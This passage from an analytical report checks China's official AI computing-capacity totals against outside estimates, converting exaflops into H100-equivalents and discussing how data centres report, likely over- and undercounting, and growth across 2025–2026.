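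The article gives no method or source for the range. Dividing 1,882 by 16 gives 118, and dividing it by 8 gives 235, so the range probably comes from those two ratios. The ratio of 16 is close to that of an H100, whose matrix circuits can do about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, a fifteenth of its 16-bit rate. Many AI chips can do little 64-bit arithmetic, so the right divisor for China's total is probably larger than 16 and the range too high.

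On the adjusted figures, China's total is about 400 to 700 times what the Top500 shows, but even this gap is weak evidence of hidden AI chips. Owners choose whether to submit machines to the list, and Jack Dongarra, one of its founders, told the newspaper in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced ones. The list also ranks machines by their measured speed on a test, whereas the official total presumably adds up rated speeds.

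The adjustment goes in the wrong direction for counting chips. An analyst who took 120 to 230 exaflops as the real total and divided it by the H100's 16-bit speed would get 120,000 to 230,000 H100e, about a tenth of the right answer.

### How data centres report

The national totals start with forms that companies fill in. In January 2025 the ministry was updating a register of computing centres. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) gave the city's operators a week to enter every centre with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each, or 250 kilowatts in total. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the register would miss a site with fewer than about 200 H100s.

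Three months later the ministry, the NDA and the state planning commission ordered a count of all computing capacity as of midnight on 31 March 2025. The Shanghai commission's April notice required telecom operators, data-centre companies and cloud providers to report the number of chips at their sites, the share made in China, capacity, spending and the proportion of racks in use. The commission threatened penalties for misreporting and forbade companies to leak or sell the data. The Chinese government therefore probably has the count of chips by site that outside analysts are trying to reconstruct, although it announces its totals in exaflops.

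The NDA also runs an annual survey. Its January 2025 rules require companies to report their combined GPU and CPU computing capacity in teraflops but do not specify a number format. It is uncertain which of these counts the 1,590 comes from. If the total includes data from the annual survey, some companies may have entered 8-bit ratings, which are twice as high as 16-bit ratings, in which case the 16-bit label on the total would be only partly accurate.

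Automatic reporting is starting to replace the forms that companies fill in. An interface manual for Xiamen's city computing platform, dated November 2025, specifies indicators that operators send daily. Zhu (2025), in *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*, reports that the first ten provincial-level regions had linked their platforms to the national one by August 2025. A year later, according to *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS* (2026), an unsigned web summary of an NDA announcement, the national platform covered 1.45 million petaflops out of a national total of 2.45 million. Figures for the other 41% presumably still come from the forms.

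The Beijing glossary counts GPUs, NPUs (processors designed for AI, such as Huawei's Ascends) and FPGAs, which are chips that the owner can reconfigure for a particular task. It sets no minimum speed, so older data-centre chips and gaming cards can count if they are in an AI server. Epoch AI's figures, which ChinaTalk's count relies on, exclude gaming cards.

### What could make the total too high or too low

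Local officials have reasons to report large numbers. Tao writes that the central government uses subsidies to encourage provinces to build somewhat ahead of demand, and that more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres. Provinces also announce targets and rankings. Guizhou aimed for 190 exaflops in 2026 and had reached 176.57 by late July, according to Gulf Daily News (2026), while the Jiangsu Provincial Government titled a 2026 publication *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide*.

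Some of the capacity may not exist yet. The April 2025 count collected data on sites that were built, under construction or only planned, so a published total overstates existing capacity unless it excludes the last two groups. China Daily's report on Guizhou mentions 50 data centres that "have been built or are under construction" and a total of 150 exaflops, but doesn't say whether that total includes the unfinished centres. Jiangsu's report is clearer because it gives 65.51 exaflops of intelligent computing for 284 operational centres.

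The totals may also count some machines twice. A telecom operator may own a building where a cloud provider keeps its servers, and the Shanghai notice went to both kinds of company. The NDA's form for national laboratories covers rented as well as owned capacity, and the company that rents out the machines may report them too. The forms list rented and owned capacity separately, so careful officials could avoid double counting.

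Other errors would make the total too low. The NDA surveys government offices, national laboratories, banks and companies, but lists no military units among its respondents. The survey also excludes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, as did the calculation behind the old series, according to CSET's translation of the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry. If the current totals follow the same rule, they omit the H200s stored in Hong Kong.

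A company with smuggled Nvidia chips must either declare them or risk a penalty for misreporting. It might declare them because the count is confidential and the Chinese government has no obvious interest in enforcing American export rules. But a company that evaded Chinese customs has a good reason not to declare them.

The official total also measures capacity rather than use. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) finds that load varies widely across China's AI computing centres and identifies those led by local governments and state-owned platforms as needing to deliver more value. Idle chips still belong in the stock, but the total overstates how much work China's chips do.

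### Comparing it with the outside estimates

The official total is best compared with chips inside China, because the Chinese surveys don't cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that there are about 1.8 million H100e inside the country, or 1.36 million without smuggled chips. The official figure of 1.6 million falls between the two, so it can't show whether companies declared their smuggled chips, or how many there were.

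The closeness of the official total to the outside estimates is still some evidence that they are roughly right. The outside estimates borrow heavily from one another, but the official total is based on reports from Chinese data centres instead of Nvidia's revenue and SemiAnalysis's supply-chain data. Two such different methods would be unlikely to have matching errors of several hundred per cent. Errors of 30% or 40% could easily cancel, though, because the official total includes weak and old chips that the outside estimates ignore and omits small and military sites.

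The official figures are less reliable for changes over time. The table converts the current series at 16 bits.

| Date | Agency | Exaflops | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | MIIT | 748 | 0.76 million |
| June 2025 | MIIT | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | NDA | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | MIIT | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| July 2026 | NDA, in a web summary | 2,450 | 2.48 million |

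The June 2025 figure, from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), implies that China added only about 40,000 H100e in three months. The Financial Times found that about that much was smuggled in during roughly the same period, and Huawei was also producing chips. The official total then rose by 810,000 H100e over the next six months. The nine-month increase of 850,000 is reasonable compared with the roughly 1 million that outside counts add for all of 2025. Probably the June figure was out of date or the agencies later counted more sites, so the year-end level is more trustworthy than the growth from one quarter to the next.

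The July 2026 figure has the weakest source in the table. It implies that China added 870,000 H100e in seven months, while under Epoch AI's forecast, Huawei would supply about 510,000 in that time. The rest could have come from smaller Chinese makers, smuggling, and chips bought in 2025 but installed later.
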